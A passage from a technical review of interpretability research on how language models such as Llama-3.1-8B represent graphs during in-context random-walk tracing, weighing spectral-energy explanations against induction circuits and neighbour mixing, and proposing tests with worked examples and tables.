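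Averaging of this kind is a form of energy minimization. On a graph where every node has degree d, moving each vector a fraction ρ of the way towards its neighbours' average changes the table of vectors H into H − (ρ/d)LH, which is one step of gradient descent on the Dirichlet energy. Under both accounts, therefore, the energy falls relative to the size of the vectors. They differ on whether the model searches for a structure or attention to neighbours produces one mechanically.

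To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues scaled Llama's word vectors to the same total size at every layer and split the energy into each eigenvector's contribution. From layer to layer, the total energy fell while the contributions of the smoothest components rose. This fits the theory, but the scaling makes such a rise likely under other theories too. For example, if the variance on the six-node ring shifts from equal weights to f(λ) = 1/λ, the hexagon's share grows from 40% to 69%. Its energy therefore grows from 0.40 to 0.69, while the total falls from 2.4 to 1.7. A model that minimized energy with a fixed amount of variance would show the same pattern. The test also compares different layers, whereas the energy-minimization hypothesis is about what happens at a fixed layer as the prompt gets longer.

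To check the assumption about attention, Yang and colleagues measured where Llama's attention goes and found that more than 72% went to the same word, graph neighbours or the first token. They left out the pattern that covers all words, since it would account for all the attention. The 72% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes attention to the first token, which does no smoothing. Also, on a four-by-four grid, a head that spread its attention evenly over a long walk would already put about 28% on the same word and its neighbours.

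The larger gap is that the theory assumes attention to graph neighbours. At the start of a prompt, the model has no information about which words are neighbours, and the theorem does not explain how attention comes to find them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to explain why attention takes this form.

The shuffled week is difficult to explain by averaging. If the new ring links days three places apart, the calendar circle is the roughest pattern on that ring, and averaging should damp it fastest. Yet the circle remained in the first two PCs. Other parts of the network must have preserved or rebuilt it, and the theorem allows this only if those parts do not outweigh the averaging.

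The team also tested a prediction about noise by giving each word in the walk a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one. The model's own output contained fewer and fewer invalid steps and eventually none. A simple table of successor counts could do the same, because on a 16-word grid each wrong successor makes up about 0.06% of the words that follow a given word, while each valid neighbour makes up about 25% or more. The result is therefore consistent with smoothing but does not favour it over copying.

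### Induction circuits

The critic who attributes the rise in accuracy to local transition statistics is Arditi. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model needs no picture of the graph. He relies on a mechanism that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had described four years earlier. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and an induction circuit uses two types:

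- A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it.
- An induction head uses that information to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, and raises their probability.

If "apple bird" appeared earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so every recalled word is a valid prediction.

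Arditi tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the four-by-four grid and walks of 1,400 words. He first ranked all 1,024 attention heads by how closely they behaved like each type of head on a separate task, in which 32 random tokens appear twice in the same order. He then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero during graph tracing. For comparison, he did the same to random heads outside the top 32 of either type.

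| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not plotted |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still present |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | lost |

A uniform guess among the 16 words would score about 0.20, because the walk spends more time at words with more neighbours. Switching off just the top four induction heads lowered accuracy to about 0.60, and switching off just the top two previous-token heads lowered it below 0.60. Accuracy still climbed as the prompt grew when the induction heads were off, but it stopped climbing when the previous-token heads were off.

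The induction-head result is the most informative. The grid remained, but the model lost most of its ability to predict, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. The previous-token result is harder to interpret. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so removing the previous-token heads disables both the copying circuit and the grid, and either loss could explain the fall to 0.30.

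Previous-token heads may also do more than copy the last word. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of repeated chunks, in which the same token had different successors in different chunks. Plain copying fails on such sequences, but some induction heads learned to attend to the successors from the right kind of chunk. When the team switched off one previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but almost completely lost the ability to choose between chunks. That previous-token head therefore carried information about a longer stretch of text. Switching off 32 such heads in Llama may likewise remove much more than the last word.

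### Evidence against copying alone

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They gave Gemma-2-27B random walks on a six-by-six grid, up to 1,024 tokens long, followed by a five-word test walk. In the main condition, neither the test walk nor any four-word piece of it had appeared earlier. In another condition, the whole test walk had appeared once near the start of the prompt. The model's scores for valid neighbours differed by only 0.1 standard deviations between the two conditions. They conclude that the model does not rely on copying alone and uses a learned representation of the graph.

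The comparison rules out copying of whole walks, but it hardly tests induction on pairs of words. The grid has 60 edges, so a walk of 1,024 tokens crosses each edge about 17 times. Repeating the test walk adds one crossing to each edge it uses, which should barely affect a mechanism that copies pairs.

Hosseini and colleagues also found that, as the context grew, the path of the activations from one word to the next became straighter in the middle layers and the scores for valid neighbours rose. Mixing in the previous token straightens a path by itself. If four successive words have unrelated vectors of equal length, the angle between successive steps is 120 degrees, but it falls to 90 degrees when each activation is the sum of the current and previous words' vectors. However, mixing of constant strength would not explain why the path straightens further in longer prompts.

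### Why one round of mixing draws a grid

Arditi explains the grid as a by-product of the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always a neighbour of "apple", so a head that adds information about the previous token mixes each word's activation with a neighbour's. Averaged over many occurrences, the activation for "apple" becomes its own vector plus the mean of its neighbours' vectors.

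He demonstrated this without a language model. He gave each of the 16 grid nodes a random vector of 4,096 numbers, and PCA of these vectors showed no structure. After he added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, once, the first two PCs showed a clear four-by-four grid.

The reason follows from the Gram matrix. Let E be the table of random vectors, with one row per node. Neighbour mixing turns E into (I + P)E, so the new Gram matrix is

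G = (I + P) EEᵀ (I + P)ᵀ

Long random vectors are almost at right angles to one another and have almost the same length, so EEᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Apart from that constant,

G ≈ (I + P)(I + P)ᵀ

On a regular graph, P is symmetric and has the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian. An eigenvector with eigenvalue μ under P has weight (1 + μ)² in G. Since μ = 1 − λ/d, this is the spectral formula with f(λ) = (2 − λ/d)², which decreases as λ increases. One step of local averaging is enough to produce the pattern that the spectral account predicts, without any search for a global structure.

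On the six-node ring, the weights are 2.25 for each vector of the hexagon pair, 0.25 for each vector of the triangle pair and 0 for the alternating vector. The hexagon pair accounts for 90% of the variance, compared with 40% for the random vectors. A second round of mixing squares the weights and raises the share to 99%. Many rounds lead to the limit in Yang and colleagues' theorem, so smoothing by attention and neighbour mixing are closely related explanations. Neither needs induction heads to produce the shape.

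The result depends on how strongly the model mixes each vector with its neighbours. If the model adds only a fifth of the neighbours' average, the weights are (1 + 0.2μ)² and the hexagon's share is 52%. If it replaced each vector with the neighbours' average, the weights would be μ², and the alternating vector would come first.

On the four-by-four grid, P is not symmetric because the nodes have different numbers of neighbours, but the PCs of G can still be computed directly. The first two have equal variance and together account for 37% of the total, and the third accounts for 13%. In the drawing, the outer rows are 80% as wide as the inner ones. Neighbour mixing therefore also produces the narrow periphery seen in Llama's grid, and the narrowing is stronger than in Yang and colleagues' limit, which gives outer rows 95% as wide as the inner ones.

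Their theorem does not quite cover the heads in Arditi's experiments. It assumes that attention to neighbours is proportional to their frequency, so a word on the border of the grid would give 44% of this attention to its inner neighbour and 22% to its corner neighbour. A previous-token head gives all of its attention to whichever neighbour came just before, which averages to a third for each neighbour over many occurrences. This is why the derivation above uses P instead of the reweighted graph.

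Individual activations support mixing. Arditi plotted each of the last 200 activations in a prompt on the first two PCs. The activations for "math" formed separate clusters depending on the previous word, and those that followed "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math". Park and colleagues' ring prompts would be a useful further test because they list random neighbouring pairs instead of a walk. If one pair directly follows another, about half of the previous tokens are not neighbours. The mixing should then be half as strong, which would lower the hexagon's share on a six-node ring from 90% to 69%.

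### The late appearance of the grid

Arditi lists several limits of his explanation. The toy model adds the neighbours' whole vectors, whereas a real attention head passes on only part of a vector, through a low-rank matrix. The toy model also has only one mixing step, while Llama has many heads, feedforward networks and 32 layers. The experiments cover only one grid, on a task that a model can solve by copying pairs of words.

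The most serious limit is that the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, although previous-token heads work from the start of a prompt. Noise in the averages is unlikely to explain the delay. Park and colleagues average about 50 occurrences of each word, which is enough to sample its two, three or four neighbours fairly evenly. Neighbour mixing of constant strength should therefore produce a grid within the first 50 tokens or so.

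Arditi suggests that Yang and colleagues' theory may give a more complete account, because it describes changes across both the prompt and the layers. The theory does include convergence with context length, but this convergence is gradual, and the theory assumes attention to neighbours. Induction heads attend to words that have followed the current word, all of which are neighbours, so they are a natural candidate for the source of extra averaging in long prompts. However, the grid remained after the top 32 induction heads were removed.

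Another possibility is that the mixing is constant but differences in ordinary meaning shrink as the prompt grows, which could move a grid that was always present into the leading PCs. Arditi's post does not test this. Until someone explains the delay, the by-product explanation accounts for the plot's shape better than for how it develops.

### Moving a word to another node

A by-product can still be useful to later layers. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the activation of the last word in a prompt. They set its first two or three PC coordinates to the average for another word, left the rest of the activation alone, and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. The table gives the success rate across 1,000 prompts and every possible target word.

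| Change to the activation | Ring | Square grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| First two PCs | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| First three PCs | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The leading PCs clearly affect the output. Park and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and the causal relationship strong but incomplete.

It is less clear that the model reads the PCs as coordinates on a map. The averages also differ because the words themselves differ, and induction heads use the current word's identity to look up its successors. In the neighbour-mixing model, the first two PCs account for 37% of the differences between the 16 words. Changing them therefore changes a large part of what identifies the word, and a copying circuit would respond by looking up the new word's successors. The gain from the third PC also suggests that the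 model uses more than position, since two coordinates already determine every node's position on a ring.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the geometry instead of moving a word within it. He ran ten walks on the same grid, found the first two PCs for each, and combined them into a three-dimensional subspace that held 93.3% of the variation among the PCs. Removing this subspace from the activations lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%. Accuracy was 89.7% after removing a random three-dimensional subspace.

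Ransome then switched off the top two previous-token heads and removed the subspace together, which hurt performance more than either ablation alone. With the top 32 heads switched off, accuracy was 28%, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, which is chance level. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the previous-token heads contribute to performance, but not all of it.

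The effect is real, but the random subspace is a weak control. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of a typical activation, while the removed subspace contains much of the difference between the words. A fairer comparison would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but do not contain the grid. The effect is also partial, since about 70% of the model's advantage over chance remained.

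Another of Ransome's results supports the mixing explanation. The ten walks gave very similar subspaces when the same words were in the same places, but barely related ones when he kept the words and shuffled their positions. He had expected the directions to depend only on the words. Mixing explains the change because it makes the directions also depend on which words are neighbours. Ransome wrongly writes that Arditi destroyed the geometry by ablating induction heads, when ablating previous-token heads did so.

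### Geometry that the model fails to use

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a model can use the geometry after the walk has ended. They call a representation inert in a given context if it is present but plays no causal role in the response. Their first experiment compared two prompt formats in the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. In one, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word.

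The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first format but struggled to in the second. The geometry was about equally good in both, or perhaps slightly better in the second. Longer prompts did not help. Good geometry therefore did not guarantee good predictions, as was also true when Arditi switched off the induction heads.

A second experiment used a task that required knowing the layout. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "map each word to the word two places below it", and asked for the answer to a new word. On four-by-four grids, the models scored only about 40%. Choosing a random neighbour would score 33% on a rule that moved one place. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead of giving a walk, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty with the rule cannot explain all the failures. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better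 on straight lines of words but failed on grids.

An induction circuit would fail in similar ways. When the walk is in the user's message, formatting tokens separate its last word from the reply, so the current token is no longer the word whose successors the circuit must look up. A rule that moves two places connects words that never follow each other, so the circuit has no pair to copy.

Lepori and colleagues also found that the words in the examples had a higher relative Dirichlet energy than the same words in the walk, so the geometry had degraded. Neighbour mixing predicts this too, because most words in the examples no longer follow a graph neighbour. These results weaken the claim that the model has given the words a new meaning it can apply elsewhere. They leave open whether the geometry helps during the walk.

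### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, the most direct attempt to separate copying from inference, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed segments of a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring in the same prompt. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. They report that with equal amounts of each walk, the activations at layer 26 contained both graphs in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that a circuit that accumulated local transitions would instead produce a single blend.

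This evidence is weaker than it sounds because PCs are always orthogonal, so any two shapes that appear in different PCs are in orthogonal subspaces. The published plots show the same projections twice, once with the grid's edges drawn in and once with the ring's. The team lists measuring the angles between the activations and the Laplacian eigenvectors as future work.

Local averaging could also preserve both shapes. If the two layouts are unrelated, the ring's smoothest pattern is close to random on the grid. Averaging over the neighbours from both walks gives that pattern an eigenvalue of about 0.43 and the grid's smoothest patterns about 0.36, compared with −0.07 for an arbitrary pattern. The leading PCs would then include patterns from both graphs, although partly mixed.

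The energy measurements do not clearly support inference either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues divided the energy by the degree-weighted variance and expected the result to fall as the model learned the graph. Instead it rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, which indicates a slightly rougher geometry, though the change is within the reported margin of 0.076. Unrelated vectors on a 16-node ring would average about 1.07, and one full round of neighbour mixing would give 0.40.

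They also fitted a model of belief to the accuracy curves and found that Llama needed more context for the grid than for the ring. They read this as a bias against more complex graphs, which a copying circuit should not show. But the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, so a 240-step walk crosses each grid edge about 10 times and each ring edge about 15 times. A copying circuit would therefore also have more examples of each pair on the ring.

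To test causation, the team paired each of 200 grid prompts with a ring prompt that ended in the same word. They ran the model on the ring prompt but replaced the activation at the last position with the one from the grid prompt. Replacing it after layer 16 moved the predictions 60% of the way from the ring's neighbours to the grid's, compared with 86% after layer 26 and 99% after layer 30.

These numbers show that the last activation contains the model's preference for one graph, but not how the model arrived at it. By layer 30 of 32, the activation already contains nearly everything that determines the next word, whichever mechanism produced it.

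The team tried to rule out copying by looking at grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring prompt. Replacing the activation raised the scores of these words too, from layer 26 onwards. However, the replacement came from a 1,400-token grid prompt in which the walk had crossed each edge about 58 times, so an induction circuit would have stored those neighbours in the activation before the transfer.

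Steering avoids part of this problem because it uses one vector for many prompts. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts and added the difference to the activations in new ring prompts. At the largest strength, this moved the predictions 45% of the way to the grid's neighbours, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and about −1% for a vector computed from shuffled labels.

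The model therefore has a general signal that distinguishes the two graphs, which copying pairs alone does not require. But a single vector has nearly the same effect whatever the current word is, so it cannot specify each word's neighbours, and the team found that neighbours absent from the prompt remained much harder to steer. They conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the graph. The steering result supports such a representation only for the choice between a grid and a ring, and it does not show that the model reads positions from a layout of the graph.

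## Tests that separate a spectral mechanism from a resemblance

Energy minimization, smoothing by attention and a single round of neighbour mixing can all produce a grid like Llama's, so the plot alone cannot show which of them is at work. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

- **Resemblance:** the activations line up with some eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph.
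- **Prediction:** a graph, a matrix and a weighting f, all fixed before anyone looks at the activations, give the right geometry.
- **Mechanism:** the network computes those eigenvectors, or its later layers use them to produce the output.

Showing a resemblance takes only a comparison after the fact, like the cosines that Park and colleagues report. Prediction is a stricter test because the analyst cannot adjust the graph or choose the components to fit the result. Karkada and colleagues come closest to meeting that standard. In their theory, one free parameter, σ, sets the strengths of all the waves, and they compared whole Gram matrices as well as plots. They also predicted how quickly a linear probe's error in decoding the year falls as the probe receives more principal components (PCs).

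Evidence for a mechanism has to come from changing something and observing the effect. Training a word-embedding model finds the eigenvectors of M*, but this does not show that any later computation depends on them. Lepori and colleagues found that a good layout can go unused, even though they chose, for each model and graph, the context length at which the geometry was best.

### Smooth data produce the same waves

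Representations can easily resemble Laplacian eigenvectors even when no process computes an eigenvector or minimizes anything. Suppose there are 100 items in a row, and each item's vector is the previous item's vector plus a random step in thousands of dimensions. The steps are almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two items is proportional to the number of steps between them. A row is a tree, so the argument about parse trees applies, and the Gram matrix must be proportional to L⁺. The PCs of this random walk are therefore the Laplacian eigenvectors of the row, with f(λ) = 1/λ. The first PC accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola.

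Take any connected graph with Laplacian L, and suppose each coordinate of the representation is a random vector with mean zero over the nodes. Let its probability density be proportional to exp(−xᵀLx/2), so that vectors with similar values at neighbouring nodes are more likely. The average Gram matrix is then proportional to L⁺, the pseudoinverse of L. Agreement with smooth eigenvectors may therefore mean only that neighbours have similar representations.

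Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance d between two members by how often the two disagreed, and converted it to 1 − exp(−d), which gives less weight to differences between large distances. Multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from a table of distances, then placed the members along two horseshoe-shaped curves, one for each party.

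Their explanation of the horseshoe requires only an ordering of the members. If members are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, and each bill divides the line at a random point, the chance that two members disagree equals the distance between them. The two leading eigenvectors are then close to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is a member's position, and they form a horseshoe when plotted against each other. With two parties, the leading eigenvector separates the parties, and the next two, one for each party, have equal eigenvalues in theory. In the data, these eigenvalues were 0.0076 and 0.0063.

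Positions along the horseshoes mostly agreed with ratings of how liberal each member was, but two Republicans with the same rating, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, were far apart because they had taken the liberal side on different bills. The shape shows that the members have an order, but it doesn't identify the process that produced that order.

Diaconis and colleagues also give a general reason for horseshoes. Their table of dissimilarities is totally positive, which they say makes the first eigenvector rise steadily along the order and the second turn once. In their formula, however, the first eigenvector is a sine that peaks about 7% of the way in from each end and then falls by 3%. This fits their data, in which the most extreme members are not quite at the tips. On a simple row of nodes, the smoothest nonconstant Laplacian eigenvector is largest in magnitude at the ends. For years or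 numbers, the tips of the curve may therefore help distinguish a Laplacian from an exponentially decaying similarity.

Small time shifts have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped curve over time, but with slightly different delays. If z(t) is the shared curve and τ is a neuron's delay, its response is approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the slope of z. PCA finds a component shaped like z, then one shaped like z′, and then one shaped like z″, which comes from the next term of the Taylor expansion. These components look like waves of rising frequency, although the neurons share only one signal. The paper treats similar components in real recordings as likely artefacts.

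Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's 2023 demonstration that smooth or shifted signals give oscillating PCs even if the signals do not oscillate. They add that very different datasets can share the same PCs. In genetics, nearby populations tend to have similar gene frequencies. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, explain that this similarity alone creates periodic patterns on maps of the PCs, which can be confused with traces of particular migrations. They built a version of PCA that models the local similarity to remove its effect.

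### Random categories as a control

Another test is whether the same geometry appears for random concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated Kiho Park and colleagues' analysis of categories using categories made of random, unrelated objects. They found the same simplexes and right angles, and also right angles between opposites such as joy and sadness.

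They attribute this to whitening, which rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction. In a high-dimensional space, this makes most of the vectors nearly orthogonal. If k words have orthogonal vectors of length one and the category's vector is their average, then the average has an inner product of 1/k with each member and with itself. The difference between a member's vector and the category's vector is therefore exactly orthogonal to the category's vector, whatever the words mean.

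This is consistent with Nava and Wyart's control, in which random parents destroyed the right angle. Their categories are words with vectors of their own, so the arithmetic of averages does not apply. The right angle is therefore informative in their procedure but automatic when category vectors are averages. A match with the simplex that the spectral account predicts for a complete graph should also be tested against random categories.

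### Why low energy is not enough

Park and colleagues standardized the activations to rule out the trivial zero-energy solution, in which all items have the same representation. They say a constant representation has infinite energy after standardization, although strictly its energy is zero divided by zero.

Even without that solution, the energy is only a single average. Let the relative energy be the average squared distance across an edge, divided by the average squared distance over all pairs, so that unrelated vectors score about 1. On the four-by-four grid it equals

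relative energy = (1/3.2) × sum over k of pₖλₖ

where pₖ is the share of the variance along the k-th non-constant Laplacian eigenvector and 3.2 is the mean of the 15 non-constant eigenvalues. Many different sets of shares have the same average. The formula also leaves out the cross terms between eigenvectors, so the energy cannot detect a representation that is non-spectral in the strong sense.

For example, suppose a model gives the eight words in the left half of the grid one vector and the eight words in the right half another. Only four of the 24 edges cross the middle, so the relative energy is 0.31. One round of neighbour mixing produces a recognizable grid but a higher relative energy, 0.57. An analyst who looked only at the energy would conclude that the two-vector model had learned the grid better. Both a proper square drawing and a collapse onto one line achieve the lowest possible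 value, 0.18.

### Four predictions for the four-by-four grid

Other measurements on the same grid separate the candidates. The following table compares four fully specified predictions:

- the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of L, with equal weight
- all the non-constant eigenvectors of L, with f(λ) = 1/λ, which is also what random smooth data give on average
- the three leading eigenvectors of A, weighted by their eigenvalues (3.24, 2.24 and 2.24)
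- one round of full-strength neighbour mixing, starting from random vectors

| Measurement | L, two eigenvectors | L, all, 1/λ | A, three eigenvectors | Neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of outer row relative to inner row | 100% | 100% | 62% | 80% |
| Variance in the first two PCs | 100% | 43% | 93% | 37% |
| Variance in the third PC | 0% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Pattern of the third PC | none | saddle | middle against border | saddle |
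| Squared distance between opposite corners | 11.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Squared distance from a corner to the nearest inner node | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Relative energy | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The squared distances use all dimensions and are multiples of the squared distance between two neighbouring inner nodes. In the saddle pattern, diagonally opposite corners have the same sign and adjacent corners have different signs.

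The energy is too similar under neighbour mixing (0.57) and the full Laplacian prediction (0.59) to tell them apart, but the row widths differ. The outer row is 80% as wide as the inner one under neighbour mixing and 100% as wide under the Laplacian prediction. A row's width is the distance between its two end nodes in the plane of the first two PCs, so it does not depend on how PCA rotates the tied pair. It also hardly depends on the strength of the mixing. If each word receives only a small fraction of its neighbours' average, the outer row is 74% as wide as the inner one, compared with 80% at full strength.

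Neighbour mixing and the adjacency matrix both narrow the border and give the same distance between opposite corners. They differ in the third PC and in the distance from a corner to the inner node diagonally next to it.

In a real model, the variance shares and distance ratios are less reliable than the row widths and the pattern of the third PC, because each word's own meaning can add a component unrelated to the graph. If that component is about equally large for every word and points in a different direction for each, it adds the same amount to every weight. This lowers the share of variance in the first two PCs and moves all the distance ratios towards 1, but leaves the row widths and the pattern of the third PC unchanged. Park and colleagues describe Llama's narrow border but do not report its width. Averaging the width ratio over many random placements of the words would show whether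 it is near 62%, 80% or 100%.

### Shuffled and smooth null models

A null model generates data without the mechanism in question, to see how often the result appears anyway. Usually, an analyst randomly reassigns the words to the nodes many times and recomputes the match each time. A commenter on the forum post *The purposeful drunkard* proposes a related test, which runs PCA on many resampled datasets with their correlations broken to get a null distribution for the eigenvalues.

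Shuffling removes all the structure, so rejecting a shuffled null shows only that the representation has some structure. Random smooth data would pass this test, and so would neighbour mixing. A more specific test needs a null model that is smooth on the same graph, such as random coordinates drawn as described above and scaled so that neighbours are, on average, as similar as they are in the activations. If the network concentrated its representation on the two smoothest eigenvectors, the first two PCs would explain far more than the 43% of variance expected on the grid, whereas neighbour mixing gives slightly less than 43%. If the activations look like the smooth null model on every measurement, their match with the eigenvectors shows nothing beyond the fact that neighbours are similar.

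### Graphs on which the candidates disagree

Rings and tori are poor test cases because any similarity that depends only on the displacement between two nodes has the same waves as its eigenvectors. Park (2024), a physicist who had no part in the graph-tracing work, finds the same in physical models (*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*). On a lattice where every site is equivalent, the PCs correspond to the lattice's own frequencies and the eigenvalues come from the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations, with no learning involved.

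A graph with very uneven degrees works better. One example is a cluster of four nodes, all linked to one another, with a tail of four more nodes attached to one of them. The leading eigenvector of A has 96% of its squared length on the cluster. If the best-connected cluster node has the value 1, the tail nodes have the values 0.37, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.02, bunched near zero. The smoothest non-constant eigenvector of L instead gives the cluster nodes similar values (−0.58 three times and −0.47) and spreads out the tail (−0.02, 0.43, 0.80 and 1). The two eigenvectors give very different drawings, so graph tracing on this graph would show which matrix is closer.

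On the long, thin 4-by-12 grid, any weighting that falls with λ leaves the grid's width out of the first two PCs, so a two-dimensional map in those PCs would count against the Laplacian prediction. Trees separate the Laplacian from exponential co-occurrence because the two make opposite predictions about whether "flower" lies farther out than "plant" or closer in.

The analyst should write down each prediction before running the model, including the layer and the number of dimensions. Otherwise, searching over layers and components will make matches easy to find for these graphs, as it did for rings.

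### Whole Gram matrices and the weighting curve

Comparing only the first two PCs discards most of the evidence. One alternative is to center the activations, compute their full Gram matrix, scale it to the prediction's total variance, and compare the two matrices entry by entry. Principal angles then test whether the leading subspaces agree, and the cross terms between eigenvectors show how much of the matrix the spectral formula does not account for.

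Lepori and colleagues used a simpler measure, the correlation between activation distance and the number of steps between nodes. A high correlation is less likely to arise by chance than low energy, but it reduces the relationship to one number. Plotting distance against steps gives more information. After one round of neighbour mixing, two words share a component only if they are at most two steps apart, so the distance stops growing at three steps. On the four-by-four grid, all pairs at least three steps apart have squared distances between 2.6 and 3. Each further round moves this plateau out by two steps. In a drawing made from smooth eigenvectors, distance keeps growing across the whole graph. On a line of 25 words, the position of the plateau would therefore give an estimate of how many rounds of mixing had taken place.

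The weighting f offers another check, since a rule that holds only for the graph used to fit it explains little. The quantity zₖᵀGzₖ gives the weight of each eigenvector, so an analyst can fit f on one graph and test it on another. On a graph where every node has degree d, full-strength neighbour mixing gives f(λ) = (2 − λ/d)², which depends on the degree. The six-node ring and the six-by-six torus both have eigenvalues 1 and 3, but the degree is 2 on the ring and 4 on the torus. The three rules below make different predictions for the weight at eigenvalue 1 divided by the weight at eigenvalue 3:

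| Weighting rule | Six-node ring | Six-by-six torus |
|---|---|---|
| f(λ) = 1/λ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| f(λ) = exp(−λ) | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Neighbour mixing | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Any fixed function of λ gives the same ratio on both graphs. A drop on the torus would favour a rule based on a normalized Laplacian, whose eigenvalues are λ/d. Neighbour mixing is one such rule, but the ratio alone cannot distinguish it from the others. The analyst would need more eigenvalues to see whether the curve has the quadratic form that mixing predicts.

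### Changing one edge

Changing the graph slightly tests predictions more sharply than comparing finished layouts. Suppose a prompt lists the pairs in the six-node ring but includes 0–1 twice as often as the others, which doubles that edge's weight. Every account predicts that nodes 0 and 1 move closer together, but the predictions differ for nodes 3 and 4, on the far side of the ring.

| Prediction | Distance between 0 and 1 | Distance between 3 and 4 |
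|---|---|---|
| L, two smoothest eigenvectors, equal weight | 45% shorter | 15% longer |
| L, all eigenvectors, 1/λ | 26% shorter | 1% shorter |
| One round of full-strength neighbour mixing | 33% shorter | unchanged |

Neighbour mixing changes only the vectors of nodes 0 and 1, because only those two words now follow a different mixture of neighbours. A second round of mixing would reach nodes 2 and 5, and a third would reach nodes 3 and 4. But the eigenvectors of L depend on all the edges, so the whole drawing changes. With equal weights on the two smoothest eigenvectors, nodes 3 and 4 must move apart to keep each coordinate at length one. A change of 15% should be measurable over many prompts, but a change of 1% would be very hard to distinguish from no change. This test can therefore confirm or exclude the two-dimensional drawing, but not the full 1/λ rule.

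The same idea works on training data. A smaller edit than the one Karkada and colleagues made to the months would also test the size of the effect. For instance, one could strengthen the link between March and September and compare how all twelve months move with what the eigenvectors of the edited M* predict.

### Order of appearance

The course of training contains information that the final layout lacks. An analyst can compute each eigenvector's weight, zₖᵀGzₖ, at many checkpoints during training and plot it over time. For graph tracing, prompt length takes the place of training time.

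The word-embedding theory predicts that patterns appear one after another, smoothest first, so on a long thin grid the first two waves along the length would appear before the first wave across the width. Neighbour mixing that gradually gets stronger would instead change several patterns at once. If a word's vector receives a fraction a of its neighbours' average, the weights on the six-node ring are (1 + a/2)² for the hexagon pair, (1 − a/2)² for the triangle pair and (1 − a)² for the alternating vector. As a rises from 0 to 1, the first weight grows while the other two shrink.

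However, rough patterns also shrink in the cross-entropy model of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, where repeated training steps, rather than attention, select the eigenvectors. So the order of appearance is good evidence against one-by-one learning when all the weights change together, but it cannot identify mixing by itself. The timing of other changes would help, because a layout that comes from previous-token heads should appear in training when those heads do.

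### Interventions along one eigenvector

None of these tests shows that the network uses the layout. To test that, an analyst has to change the activations along the direction for one eigenvector and observe the predictions. The direction for eigenvector zₖ is the sum of the words' mean activations, each multiplied by that word's entry in zₖ. Moving the last word's activation along this direction changes the word's position in one smooth pattern. On the grid, a move along the horizontal pattern should shift the predicted next words to another column without changing the row.

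Random directions are too weak a control for this intervention. A better control assigns the eigenvector's 16 values to the words in a scrambled order and builds a direction from them. This scrambled direction also separates the words, so the analyst can scale both interventions to change the activation by the same share of the differences between words. If later layers use positions on the map, the real eigenvector should change the predictions more, and in the direction the map implies. If they use only the word's identity, the two interventions should have similar effects.

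A straight line of words allows an even clearer test. The analyst numbers the words in order and replaces the final activation with the average of the mean activations for words 5 and 7, which lies close to word 6 on the map. A network that reads positions should therefore predict word 6's neighbours, words 5 and 7. An induction circuit would look up the successors of words 5 and 7, which are 4, 6, 6 and 8, so its top prediction would be word 6. Neighbour mixing adds some of word 6's vector to the average, but word 6 should still come first. The analyst can therefore distinguish the two accounts by checking which word the model ranks as most likely.

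For each test in the table below, the middle columns give the outcome expected if the layout comes from smooth data or local mixing, and the outcome expected if the network lays out or reads the items by the leading Laplacian eigenvectors.

| Test | Smooth data or local mixing | Spectral mechanism | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
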